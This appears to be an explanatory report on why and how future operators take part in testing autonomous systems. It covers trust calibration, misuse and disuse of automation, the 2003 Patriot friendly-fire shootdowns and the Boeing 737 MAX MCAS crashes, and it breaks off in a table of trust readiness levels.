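# Involving operators in the testing of autonomous systems: familiarity, trust and appropriate reliance

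## What do testing, trust and appropriate reliance mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Examples are a truck that drives itself in a convoy, a missile battery that identifies incoming targets, and a software agent that works through a task. Operators, or end users, are the people who will use, supervise or command such a system in real work, as opposed to the engineers who build it and the professionals who test it. Some organisations involve future operators in testing before a system enters service, partly to find out how well the people and the system work together, and partly to teach the people when to rely on it. Most guidance on this practice is military, and further evidence comes from fields such as aviation, driving and medicine.

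A crew has a vehicle that can drive itself. For several weeks the crew has watched it cross flat, open ground without trouble, the only kind of ground its developers trained the driving software on. Now the route leads over a mountain pass. The crew is tired, and its commander has to decide whether to let the vehicle drive. The crew has learned something about the vehicle from those weeks, but nobody has checked how much of it applies to loose rock and hairpin bends. The vehicle might manage well, or it might leave the road at the first bend.

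### What testing is for and who takes part

Organisations test a system to learn what it can do before they depend on it. Under US military policy, test results should help engineers and decision-makers manage risk, measure technical progress and judge whether the system works in its missions. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to establish where the system is effective, where it is ineffective or unsafe, and where its performance is still uncertain. The performance of the crew's vehicle in the mountain pass is still uncertain. A test report that gave only a success rate on flat ground would omit this uncertainty, which is what the commander most needs to know about.

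Developmental testing is meant to find faults and guide changes while engineers are still designing and building a system. The contractor's staff usually do the earliest work, and independent government testers join them. Much of the testing happens in simulators or on single components, with a specialist at the controls. It can also cover more than hardware and software. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion guidebook, includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (defined below) among the subjects for this stage, in part to avoid costly rework.

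Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions with typical operators to judge whether the system is fit for use. Operational test agencies run these tests in the US services. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the agencies to evaluate effectiveness (roughly, whether the system gets its mission done) and suitability (roughly, whether the people who receive it can operate, maintain and support it).

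In the traditional sequence, operators usually encounter a system late, when changing it is expensive. A user touchpoint is an event where future operators try or comment on a system still in development. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends that contractor, developmental and operational testing overlap, because developers now revise the software in short cycles.

### Approving, supervising or absent

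The guidebook distinguishes three degrees of human involvement in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. In the example, the vehicle would propose a path and wait for the driver to accept it. With a human on the loop, the vehicle drives while the driver watches and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human out of the loop, the vehicle drives with nobody overseeing it.

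One system can move between these degrees during a single trip. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that navigates clear roads unaided, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals for a remote operator to steer it past, then resumes on its own. Testers have to cover the steady driving and the handovers, including the case where the system needs a human to intervene and no one does.

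How people rely on the system depends on how involved they are in its operation. A driver in the loop relies on the vehicle by accepting its proposals, and a driver on the loop relies on it by leaving the controls alone. When nobody is watching, the commander makes the whole decision in advance by sending the vehicle out, and a mistake in that decision is the hardest to correct.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

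Everyday speech runs these words together, but they name different things, and a tester observes them in different ways.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how dependable it is under stated conditions. The Department of Defense puts effective performance first, followed by safety, security, reliability and several other qualities, including the ability to report problems that the system cannot handle. The conditions matter because, as Razin and Alexander (2024) stress in *Developing AI Trust*, trustworthiness changes with the goal, the environment and the level of risk. The crew's vehicle therefore has one degree of trustworthiness on flat ground and another, so far unknown, in the mountains.

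Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it more strictly as an attitude that rests on beliefs about the system and leads to an intention to use it. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from that intention, either letting the system act or following its advice.

Lee and See separate the stages because other factors intervene between them. An operator may trust the automation but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Conversely, an exhausted crew might hand over the driving on the pass while doubting that the vehicle can manage it. A tester therefore cannot infer that operators trust a system just because they use it.

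Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two ways reliance can go wrong their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Neither error is rare, according to research cited in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001).

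Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms, which become a problem when designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose a warning light catches nearly every fault and comes on wrongly in only 1 check out of 100. If real faults turn up in 1 check out of 1,000, about ten warnings in every eleven will be false. An operator who stops responding has learned accurately from experience, but will also miss the real fault. Parasuraman and Riley use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may stem from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

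### Why the aim is matched trust

Appropriate reliance means relying on the system where it does better than the alternative and not where it does worse. So even a mediocre automatic driver may be the right choice at night if the human driver can barely stay awake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew's drives are split equally between flat ground and mountains. On flat ground, the vehicle gets into trouble on 2 drives in 100 and a human driver on 5. In the mountains, the vehicle gets into trouble on 20 and the human on 8. Overall, the crew would get into trouble on 6.5 drives in 100 if it always drove by hand, 11 if it trusted the vehicle everywhere, and 5 if it used the autonomy only on flat ground. Persuading the crew to trust the vehicle more, without teaching it where to do so, would leave it worse off than if it always drove by hand.

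The match between an operator's trust and the system's actual performance across conditions is calibration. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They add two further qualities that an overall average would hide:

- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in what the system can do produces only a small drop in trust.
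- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A crew might reasonably trust the vehicle to hold its speed but not to spot a washed-out verge, and its trust ought to change when the ground does.

The trust of the crew at the foot of the pass may be perfectly calibrated for flat ground. Any problem would be one of specificity, meaning that the crew's trust does not distinguish between flat ground and the pass.

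Razin and Alexander argue on these grounds that designers of military systems should not necessarily try to maximise trust. They point out that vendors have an interest in high trust, whereas testers should assess trust and trustworthiness accurately and help align the two. A test can therefore succeed by making operators trust a system less, as when the vehicle drives badly in the mountains and the crew becomes wary of it there. Measuring whether reliance is appropriate is harder and has its own methods.

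### Where an operator's trust comes from

In *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with things like age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the setting, the task and the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from past experience with automation.

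The evidence that Lee and See collected does not support the assumption that people disposed to trust are the ones who overtrust. In one experiment, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they observe.

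*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) applies all three layers to a friendly-fire incident in Iraq. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot battery, part of a highly automated missile defence system, misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic engagement mode, it fired within seconds, killing the pilot. For the dispositional layer, Konaev and colleagues note that Patriot operators were relatively young and junior. For the situational layer, they note that the crews were guarding advancing troops against a threatened chemical attack. As for learned trust, exercises had reinforced a habit of deferring to the system and given operators too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles.

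This is an after-the-fact reading of one incident, and it cannot show how much each layer contributed. The point about age and rank seems the weakest. The sequence of events also suggests that trust was only part of the problem. An order to ready the launchers had a different effect in automatic mode than it would have had otherwise, so it mattered whether the people giving and carrying out the order had that mode in mind.

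Testing with operators mainly affects learned trust, because a test team can influence which experiences operators have with the system before they need to rely on it. The team can do little about a soldier's personality, and the Department of Defense leaves military leaders to manage such individual differences through education and training.

### Mental models and the edges of experience

In this field, familiarity means knowledge of how a system behaves that comes from using it. It affects reliance through the operator's mental model, a working picture of the system used to predict what it will do next. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier in a partly unmanned convoy who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. According to Razin and Alexander, training, reputation and resemblance to other technology also shape the mental model. They report strong evidence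 that people who can predict how a system will change over time have better calibrated trust in its capability, but warn that too much confidence in one's own model can do harm.

The crew's picture of its vehicle is accurate for flat ground, where the crew formed it. To decide about the pass, the crew also needs boundary awareness, which is knowing the conditions under which the system works well, works badly or is untested. Weeks of good driving may not provide this awareness, and Lee and See's distinction between three types of information that can support trust helps to show why. Performance information concerns what the system does and has done. The crew has plenty of it, all from flat ground. Process information concerns how the system works. If the crew knew that the software finds its path by looking for level ground, it could guess that the vehicle might have trouble on a slope. Purpose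 information concerns what the designers built the system to do. From one sentence of it ("we trained this on flat terrain"), the crew would learn that its experience with the vehicle does not apply in the mountains. Operators can get process and purpose information from a briefing or from explainable AI (XAI), which is a set of methods for giving people reasons for a system's outputs or actions. Using the vehicle on easy ground will not reliably provide either type.

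The Patriot crews were in a similar position. By Razin and Alexander's account, the system intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 campaign, so trust in it against missiles was well supported. Trust in its handling of friendly aircraft had less support. Army testing before the war had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties during the campaign, many with features that none of those tests had included. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and the means to question the system's reports but had been trained to trust it.

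The Department of Defense manual now requires operational testing to cover this. Test agencies must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions across its operating envelope, the range of conditions it is meant to handle, and when it leaves that envelope. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The crew in the example would probably do well on the flat-ground part of that evaluation, but its weeks of experience would have given it no practice for the rest.

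## Why should future operators take part in testing?

Bringing future operators into a test takes them away from other duties. It also makes the results noisier, because crews differ from one another more than copies of a machine do. People who recommend it anyway give four arguments, usually together. The arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Operators are part of what enters service

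When an army sends out self-driving trucks with crews, the outcome of a trip depends on both. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland held a workshop on testing military AI in January 2021. The resulting ARLIS report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, argues that testers who leave out the operator have not properly evaluated the system.

The argument also assumes that separate scores for the machine and the crew are not enough to predict how they will perform together. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers have two versions of a truck's driving software. Over 1,000 decisions, the older version makes 50 mistakes, most of them obvious, and the crew catches 40. The newer version makes only 30, but they look like sensible driving and the crew catches 6. With either version, the crew also causes about 10 bad outcomes by overriding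 correct decisions. The older version leaves about 20 bad outcomes in total and the newer one about 34, even though a test of the software alone would have favoured the newer version.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) write in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that the performance of people and autonomous machines together is typically sensitive to the details of how and when they interact. This is a reason to include future operators in testing. It would matter much less in practice if machine-only tests consistently led to the same choice of design as trials with typical operators, because the cheaper machine-only tests would then be enough. The reason is also weaker for systems that run unmonitored, although someone still has to decide where to send them.

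### Operators do things that engineers did not plan for

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that operators would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. They were wrong about how crews used the computer, and a crew could probably have corrected them.

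Ding also cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its crew had regularly disabled a touch screen on the navigation system to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its ship crews only after the collision, and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

This argument supports operator testing only if the unplanned behaviour appears during the test, which is a demanding condition. Sparrow and colleagues discuss crashes in which Tesla cars, driving semi-autonomously, ran into stationary fire engines while their drivers were distracted. They say it was perhaps unrealistic for the designers to rely on drivers to stay alert with nothing to do. They also suggest that drivers become overconfident over time, so an afternoon's trial with attentive volunteers might not have revealed the problem.

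Ding accepts that even well-involved operators may not foresee every situation in which they will use a system. The argument for involving them would face a more serious objection if operators in trials mostly found problems that specialists had already recorded, or if trials rarely revealed the problems that later caused accidents.

### The division of work gets harder to change

Designers decide early which tasks the machine will do, which people will do, and whether each can interrupt the other. Sparrow and colleagues think that bringing operators in late, as is traditional, is unlikely to work for machines that perceive, reason or choose actions. They write that there is no theory for dividing such work, so developers have to experiment early with actual operators or close surrogates.

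The claim about cost comes from experience with procurement. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes an "irreversible waterfall" from requirements to design, testing and field use. Most serious evaluation happens when the system is nearly complete, and by then there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Ding reports Hawley's recollection that an early Patriot interface was so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but that the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

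This evidence is only suggestive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that people make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, but that figure does not measure the cost of reversing them. Three of Ding's four main cases are accidents, so they cannot show how often systems developed in the same way avoided accidents.

The fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its tools in short cycles with user feedback, supplied the planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the growing number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, using comments from the people running the operation. Ding notes that this was a single mission. The case also shows that some late changes can take little effort if developers have prepared for them, although fixing an overload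 is easier than reassigning work between people and a machine.

Trials can also come too early. Hawley admits that human factors specialists (who study how people work with equipment) give better advice once a prototype exists than while engineers are still developing the system. The best time for a trial is therefore when operators have a prototype to try and engineers can still change the system.

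### Using a system teaches operators where it fails

Hawley argues that crews have to learn through experience when they can trust a system and when they need to check it more closely. Endsley (2019) similarly argues that operators need practice in detecting, diagnosing and responding to failures, not just a written description of them. Endsley made this argument in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, testimony to the US Congress for a professional society of human factors specialists.

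This argument holds only if the test meets stricter conditions than the others require. The test has to include failures as well as successes. What operators learn has to remain true of the version that enters service, which may behave differently after engineers fix the faults. The participants also have to be people who will operate the system or teach others. A retired driver can expose a confusing display just as well as a serving driver, but teaching the retired driver the truck's limits doesn't help the crew that will operate it.

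Experiments are needed to show whether hands-on experience improves trust and use. If operators who had only a good briefing or course judged the system's limits just as well, this reason for involving them in tests would no longer hold.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 ten days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's inquiry into what had gone wrong with the crews' oversight of the system.

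Hawley begins with the Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the mode's control logic from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft and misidentification is more likely. Hawley took part in early studies suggesting that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use it.

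The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came out of the war very pleased with the system, although outside experts disputed how many Scuds it had hit. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automation in air defence and urged system and training developers to be cautious, without success. The Army then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews.

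Hawley's analysis helps explain why the crews habitually deferred to the system. Their training concentrated on certifying them for duty, and the Army's board of inquiry later criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The official position was that crews should trust the Patriot without question. Hawley concludes that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

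The second shootdown also involved an improvised procedure. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired a missile. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had adopted this arrangement in the middle of a campaign, within ten days of the first shootdown, so a pre-war test is unlikely to have covered it.

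The case is good evidence for testing people and machine together. The machine handled ballistic missiles well, but testing it against them would have shown little about what happened when crews supervised it among friendly aircraft.

The Patriot case gives less support to the idea that involving operators reveals problems in time, because several of its problems were already known. Ding reports that operational testing had identified the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training, and the system went on to make this mistake with the Tornado. Exercises had also revealed trouble telling friend from foe, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Finding a fault with operators present does little good if nobody has the authority,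 money and will to act on it.

Hawley's 1992 warning also complicates the case for operator testing, because Hawley based it on published research and long experience with air defence systems, without running a new trial. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said that Hawley had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious stake in this account, but the warning came 11 years before the events. Hawley also says that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often they will occur.

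Short courses, rote drills and frequent reassignment are training and personnel problems. Including a few crews in a test would not have solved them for the rest. It is also unclear whether better training would have helped much. Ding, unlike Razin and Alexander, thinks that even experienced crews would have had very little time or information for overriding the system. If Ding is right, the system's design had to provide most of the remedy.

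After the war, the Army changed the firing procedure, added similar incidents to its training and encouraged trainees to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. This is some of the best evidence for testing with operators, because the tests exposed a weakness that remained after both the equipment and the training had changed.

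### The automatic trim system of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people aboard. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS is simpler than the automation in a self-driving truck, but it moved a control surface without a command from the pilots, and Boeing relied on the pilots to cope if it activated wrongly.

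Boeing added MCAS because new, larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor reported such an angle while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still reported a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

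The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing relied on four assumptions that were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
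- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately act to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Another assumption concerned how quickly pilots would respond. The FAA chartered a panel of US and foreign regulators and NASA specialists, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the aircraft's certification. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel explains that FAA guidance for flight tests often allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which was not supposed to give the pilot much trouble.

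The panel found no studies to support those times. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who know exactly which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, whereas a pilot on a routine passenger flight expects no malfunction. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would produce. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose went down. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might cause this, such as a false reading from the angle sensor, which would also have set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".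 It kept that classification after expanding MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and having pilots evaluate it again in a simulator.

A false sensor reading then occurred on three flights, and the crews received those other warnings as well. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none matched Boeing's assumptions:

- On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018, the crew eventually cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* credits a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, with recognising the problem.
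- The next day a different Lion Air crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, which they did not fully counter, and the aircraft crashed.
- On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches, but with the aircraft already out of trim. After some two and a half minutes of pulling hard on the controls, they turned the power back on, presumably, Endsley writes, because they could no longer hold the nose up. MCAS acted again and the aircraft crashed.

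The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. The NTSB said it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its conclusion concerns Boeing's assumptions and does not divide the blame for the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had singled out MCAS for extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody had designed test cases to check whether pilots could manage it.

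Boeing did involve pilots in its simulator tests, but the tests lacked a realistic failure and assurance that ordinary airline pilots would respond as assumed when given no warning. It is unclear from this case which gap mattered more. Airline pilots might have coped well with the simplified failure, and test pilots might have noticed the danger if Boeing had given them the full set of alarms. Endsley recommends addressing both gaps by testing normal events and failures with a representative sample of operators from outside the design process, and recording what they do, how long they take and what mistakes they make.

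Other failings had little to do with operator testing, and some were in the engineering. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, while Endsley points out that the version for a US Air Force tanker compared two and could act only once. Pilots also knew nothing about MCAS because it was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. The removal meant that the FAA board responsible for assessing training needs was not fully aware of it either.

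After the first crash, the FAA issued an expanded emergency procedure. Boeing worked on new procedures and training, and on a software update with extra layers of protection. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended basing reaction times on scientific studies and having test pilots wait the full validated time before starting to recover.

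Progress on the human factors recommendations seems to have been slow. In May 2023, more than three years after the investigators made them, an industry working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) presented GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) as a way to open discussion with regulators and a step towards carrying out the recommendations.

### Could better engineering, training or limits do the same job?

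In both cases, a sceptic could point to a remedy other than operator testing. Comparing two sensors would probably have kept the false readings from triggering MCAS, and keeping the Patriot out of automatic mode around friendly aircraft would have required crews to approve each shot. On this view, organisations should build safer machines, train people properly on the finished product and forbid uses that nobody has shown to be safe. Operator trials would then be an expensive way to learn what competent engineers and specialists already know. Ding concedes that for commercial software adapted to military use, incorporating operators' feedback may cost too much.

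The engineering part of this view has strong support. The Joint Authorities Technical Review favours fail-safe design, in which engineers remove or reduce hazards and rely as little as possible on pilots to prevent an accident. A technical safeguard works even when the crew is tired, and every aircraft of that type has it.

But engineers have to know which hazards deserve that effort, and operator testing can help them find out. In aircraft certification, the severity of a hazard determines how strict the design requirements are. Boeing's "major" classification assumed that pilots would respond in time. A realistic trial with airline pilots might have led to a more severe classification, and so to stricter requirements for the equipment. This argument is weaker where designers can remove a hazard completely, whatever the operator does.

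Limits on use can be quick and easy to impose, but they may prevent the system from doing much of what it is for. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign. Hawley says this effectively took the system out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to wait for permission, and it was luck that no more came. Limits can also lapse, as the Army's original guidance against automatic mode did after the apparent success of 1991. Someone also has to find out where the limits should lie, and for a supervised system that depends partly on what its operators can manage.

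Training after delivery is the strongest alternative to taking part in testing, at least for teaching people when to rely on a system. It can reach every operator, not just the few who take part in a test. It uses the version that people will operate, and instructors can repeat rare failures in a simulator as often as they like. Endsley cites a NASA study in which pilots had an 86% chance of responding correctly to "textbook" emergencies they had trained for intensively, compared with 7% for emergencies they had not trained for.

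Those figures also show the weakness of relying on training alone, since instructors can prepare people only for failures that someone has identified. Nobody could train airline pilots to handle a faulty MCAS while the people setting the training did not fully know about it. The Ethiopian crew had the FAA's new written procedure and used the switches it called for, but still crashed. Hawley adds that extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most, are hard to reproduce in simulators. Endsley argues that training cannot overcome a poor design in the long run, and mentions an experiment in which researchers recreated an automation accident and 10 of 12 pilots made the original crew's error.

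Training after delivery therefore looks like the better way to teach a whole workforce, and teaching is the weakest of the four reasons for putting operators into tests. Tests with operators are more valuable for finding out what the training needs to cover, early enough for engineers to remove some of the problems so that training doesn't have to cover them.

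## How are operators brought into testing, and what do the rules require?

Operators' role in testing changes as a system moves from concept to service. Suppose an army wants supply trucks that drive themselves in convoy while a crew of two supervises from one of them. Their path to service here follows US military guidance and a parallel example from space. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators would take part in developing software that docks one satellite with another. That mission is also hypothetical, although the paper came out of a partnership between the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office.

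### From a mock-up to trucks in service

Operators are first involved before there is a truck. They sit in front of screens sketched on paper while a developer talks them through a route on which the lead truck loses track of the road and a civilian car cuts into the convoy. The developer notes what information the operators look for, what they expect the trucks to do and when they would want to take over. Almost everything about the design can still change, including how many trucks one crew supervises. In the docking example, the developers decide who the operator will be while they have only a crude simulation. Operators then suggest which settings they might want to adjust and, after watching demonstrations, what readings they would need to judge whether an approach is safe. At this stage, though, operators are guessing, because they have never used the machine.

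In a simulator, the crew can make mistakes without damaging anything. Developers can disable a sensor or hide a boulder in dust, then record what the crew notices, how long it takes to act and whether the action helps. They can still change the driving software, the alarms and the procedure for handing over control. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires test strategies to include simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions, and requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings. Boeing's simulator sessions for the 737 MAX would have failed such a check because they left out the accompanying alarms.

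Developers can also mix real and simulated parts, an approach known as live, virtual and constructive testing. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, a constructive spacecraft exists only in a computer, a virtual one might be a physical simulator on the ground, and a live one is in orbit. A team could begin with two constructive spacecraft and later pair a live one with a simulated partner. It could then fly two live spacecraft 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart, and only after that let them approach each other. The army could similarly have a real truck brake for simulated pedestrians in an empty field, so the crew could see how the truck behaves without anyone standing in front of it.

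Once a prototype can drive, the army can hold a user touchpoint, in which a crew from an ordinary transport unit drives the truck for a few days and tells the engineers what is wrong with it. The engineers keep the truck's logs as well as the crew's comments, because people do not always remember or report what they did. Software and displays are still fairly easy to change at this point, but the crew's seats are not. If no prototype truck is ready, the engineers can put the driving software on a different vehicle. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems includes such "surrogate platforms" among its methods.

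Testing can begin before the software controls the truck. Hobbs and colleagues describe letting autonomous software choose actions without carrying them out, so that operators can check its decisions safely. NASA used this approach to introduce AEGIS, software that selects targets for a Mars rover to study. The team let it carry out more and more of the planning steps before letting it perform the whole activity. For the truck, this would mean displaying a proposed path while a soldier drives. The crew would learn whether the proposals were sensible, but would get no practice taking over from a truck that was already making a mistake.

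Operators can also give the system harder tasks as they gain confidence. During European Space Agency trials of an autonomous rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, the operations team came to trust the rover's autonomy over several days and moved on to increasingly complex operations. The rover performed as expected throughout, so the team would have learned little about what happens when it fails.

Some organisations involve operators in a programme for longer than a touchpoint. In 2025 the US Air Force established an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for its drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Airmen in the unit work out how to use the aircraft while companies are still developing them.

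In formal developmental testing, professional testers run the truck through planned conditions and bring in operators for whatever depends on people, such as taking control when the truck can't continue on its own. They also test the truck's safeguards, such as runtime assurance, in which a separate program monitors the truck and intervenes if the truck is about to cross a safety limit. NASA's Curiosity rover has a similar safeguard that checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. Operators need to see such a safeguard work before they can depend on it.

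Engineers can still correct faults during developmental testing, but by then giving a task back to the crew may require a new cab layout or more soldiers. Changing the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system, is often easier. The Department of Defense wants developmental tests to inform both the engineers and the people who write that plan.

For the operational test, whole crews run convoys under realistic conditions. Testers record whether the supplies arrive. The department's manual also lists things to evaluate about the people and machine together, including how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, whether users have confidence in it and whether their instructions are good enough. The list includes workload, which the manual defines as how much work the system can handle, although human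 factors specialists normally use the word for the demands on the operator. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a test team could measure both kinds of workload.

If the crews do badly, the army can still change their training, the procedures and the roads where it allows the autonomy. It can also change the software, but then it has to work out which earlier results still apply. The manual requires test plans to identify how the system's performance is changing and how the changes relate to previous tests. They must also state whether developers will retrain any of the system's AI models during the test.

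Testing continues after the trucks enter service. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational tests. Test organisations must document unexpected outcomes and support monitoring of the system, for example with automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier software version if a new one causes problems. Crews report information that the logs cannot capture, such as why they switched the autonomy off. Crews also need to know what has changed after an update or a return to earlier software.

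### Letting operators use the system as they choose

In a scripted test, the test team decides the route, the events and when the crew switches on the autonomy. In free-play testing, the team gives the crew a mission, such as delivering fuel by dusk, lets them use the trucks as they choose, and intervenes only for safety. The crew may ignore a feature, use one in a way nobody intended, or switch the autonomy off after the first scare.

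Free play is a good way to discover behaviour that engineers did not plan for. Sailors on the USS John S. McCain had a habit of disabling the touch screen used for steering. A few days of free play might have revealed this habit, but a script that required them to steer with the screen would have hidden it. Patriot crews' continuing trouble with unscripted events in operational tests is another reason to give crews some freedom.

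The drawback is that operators choose the conditions, which makes the results hard to compare. The invented vehicle from earlier gets into trouble on 2 flat drives in 100 and on 20 mountain drives in 100. A scripted test with equal numbers of each would find trouble on 11 drives in 100. A cautious crew in free play might use the autonomy on nine flat drives for every mountain drive, and the team would record trouble on only 3.8 in 100. That figure could be a fair forecast of what cautious crews will experience, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of how the vehicle performs in the mountains, where the team would have data from very few drives.

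Free play may also produce no failures if failures are rare. A test team can get around this by secretly planting one, such as a blocked sensor, and leaving the crew to deal with it. It can also use free play to find out what crews do, then write scripts that repeat the worrying cases often enough to count them. This works best if the free play comes early, because engineers may have no time to investigate if a crew first does something surprising in the operational test.

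### The nine trust readiness levels

Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9 using technology readiness levels, which NASA first developed in the 1970s. Hobbs and colleagues think this scale is not enough for autonomy. It is based on the assumption that a human controller will supply judgement, whereas an autonomous system is given some of that controller's authority. They propose two scales, one for the readiness of the autonomy and one for trust. The trust scale specifies who has to find the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions.

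| Trust level | Who judges | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept's performance is acceptable |
| 2 | Designer | Performance on the task is understandable |
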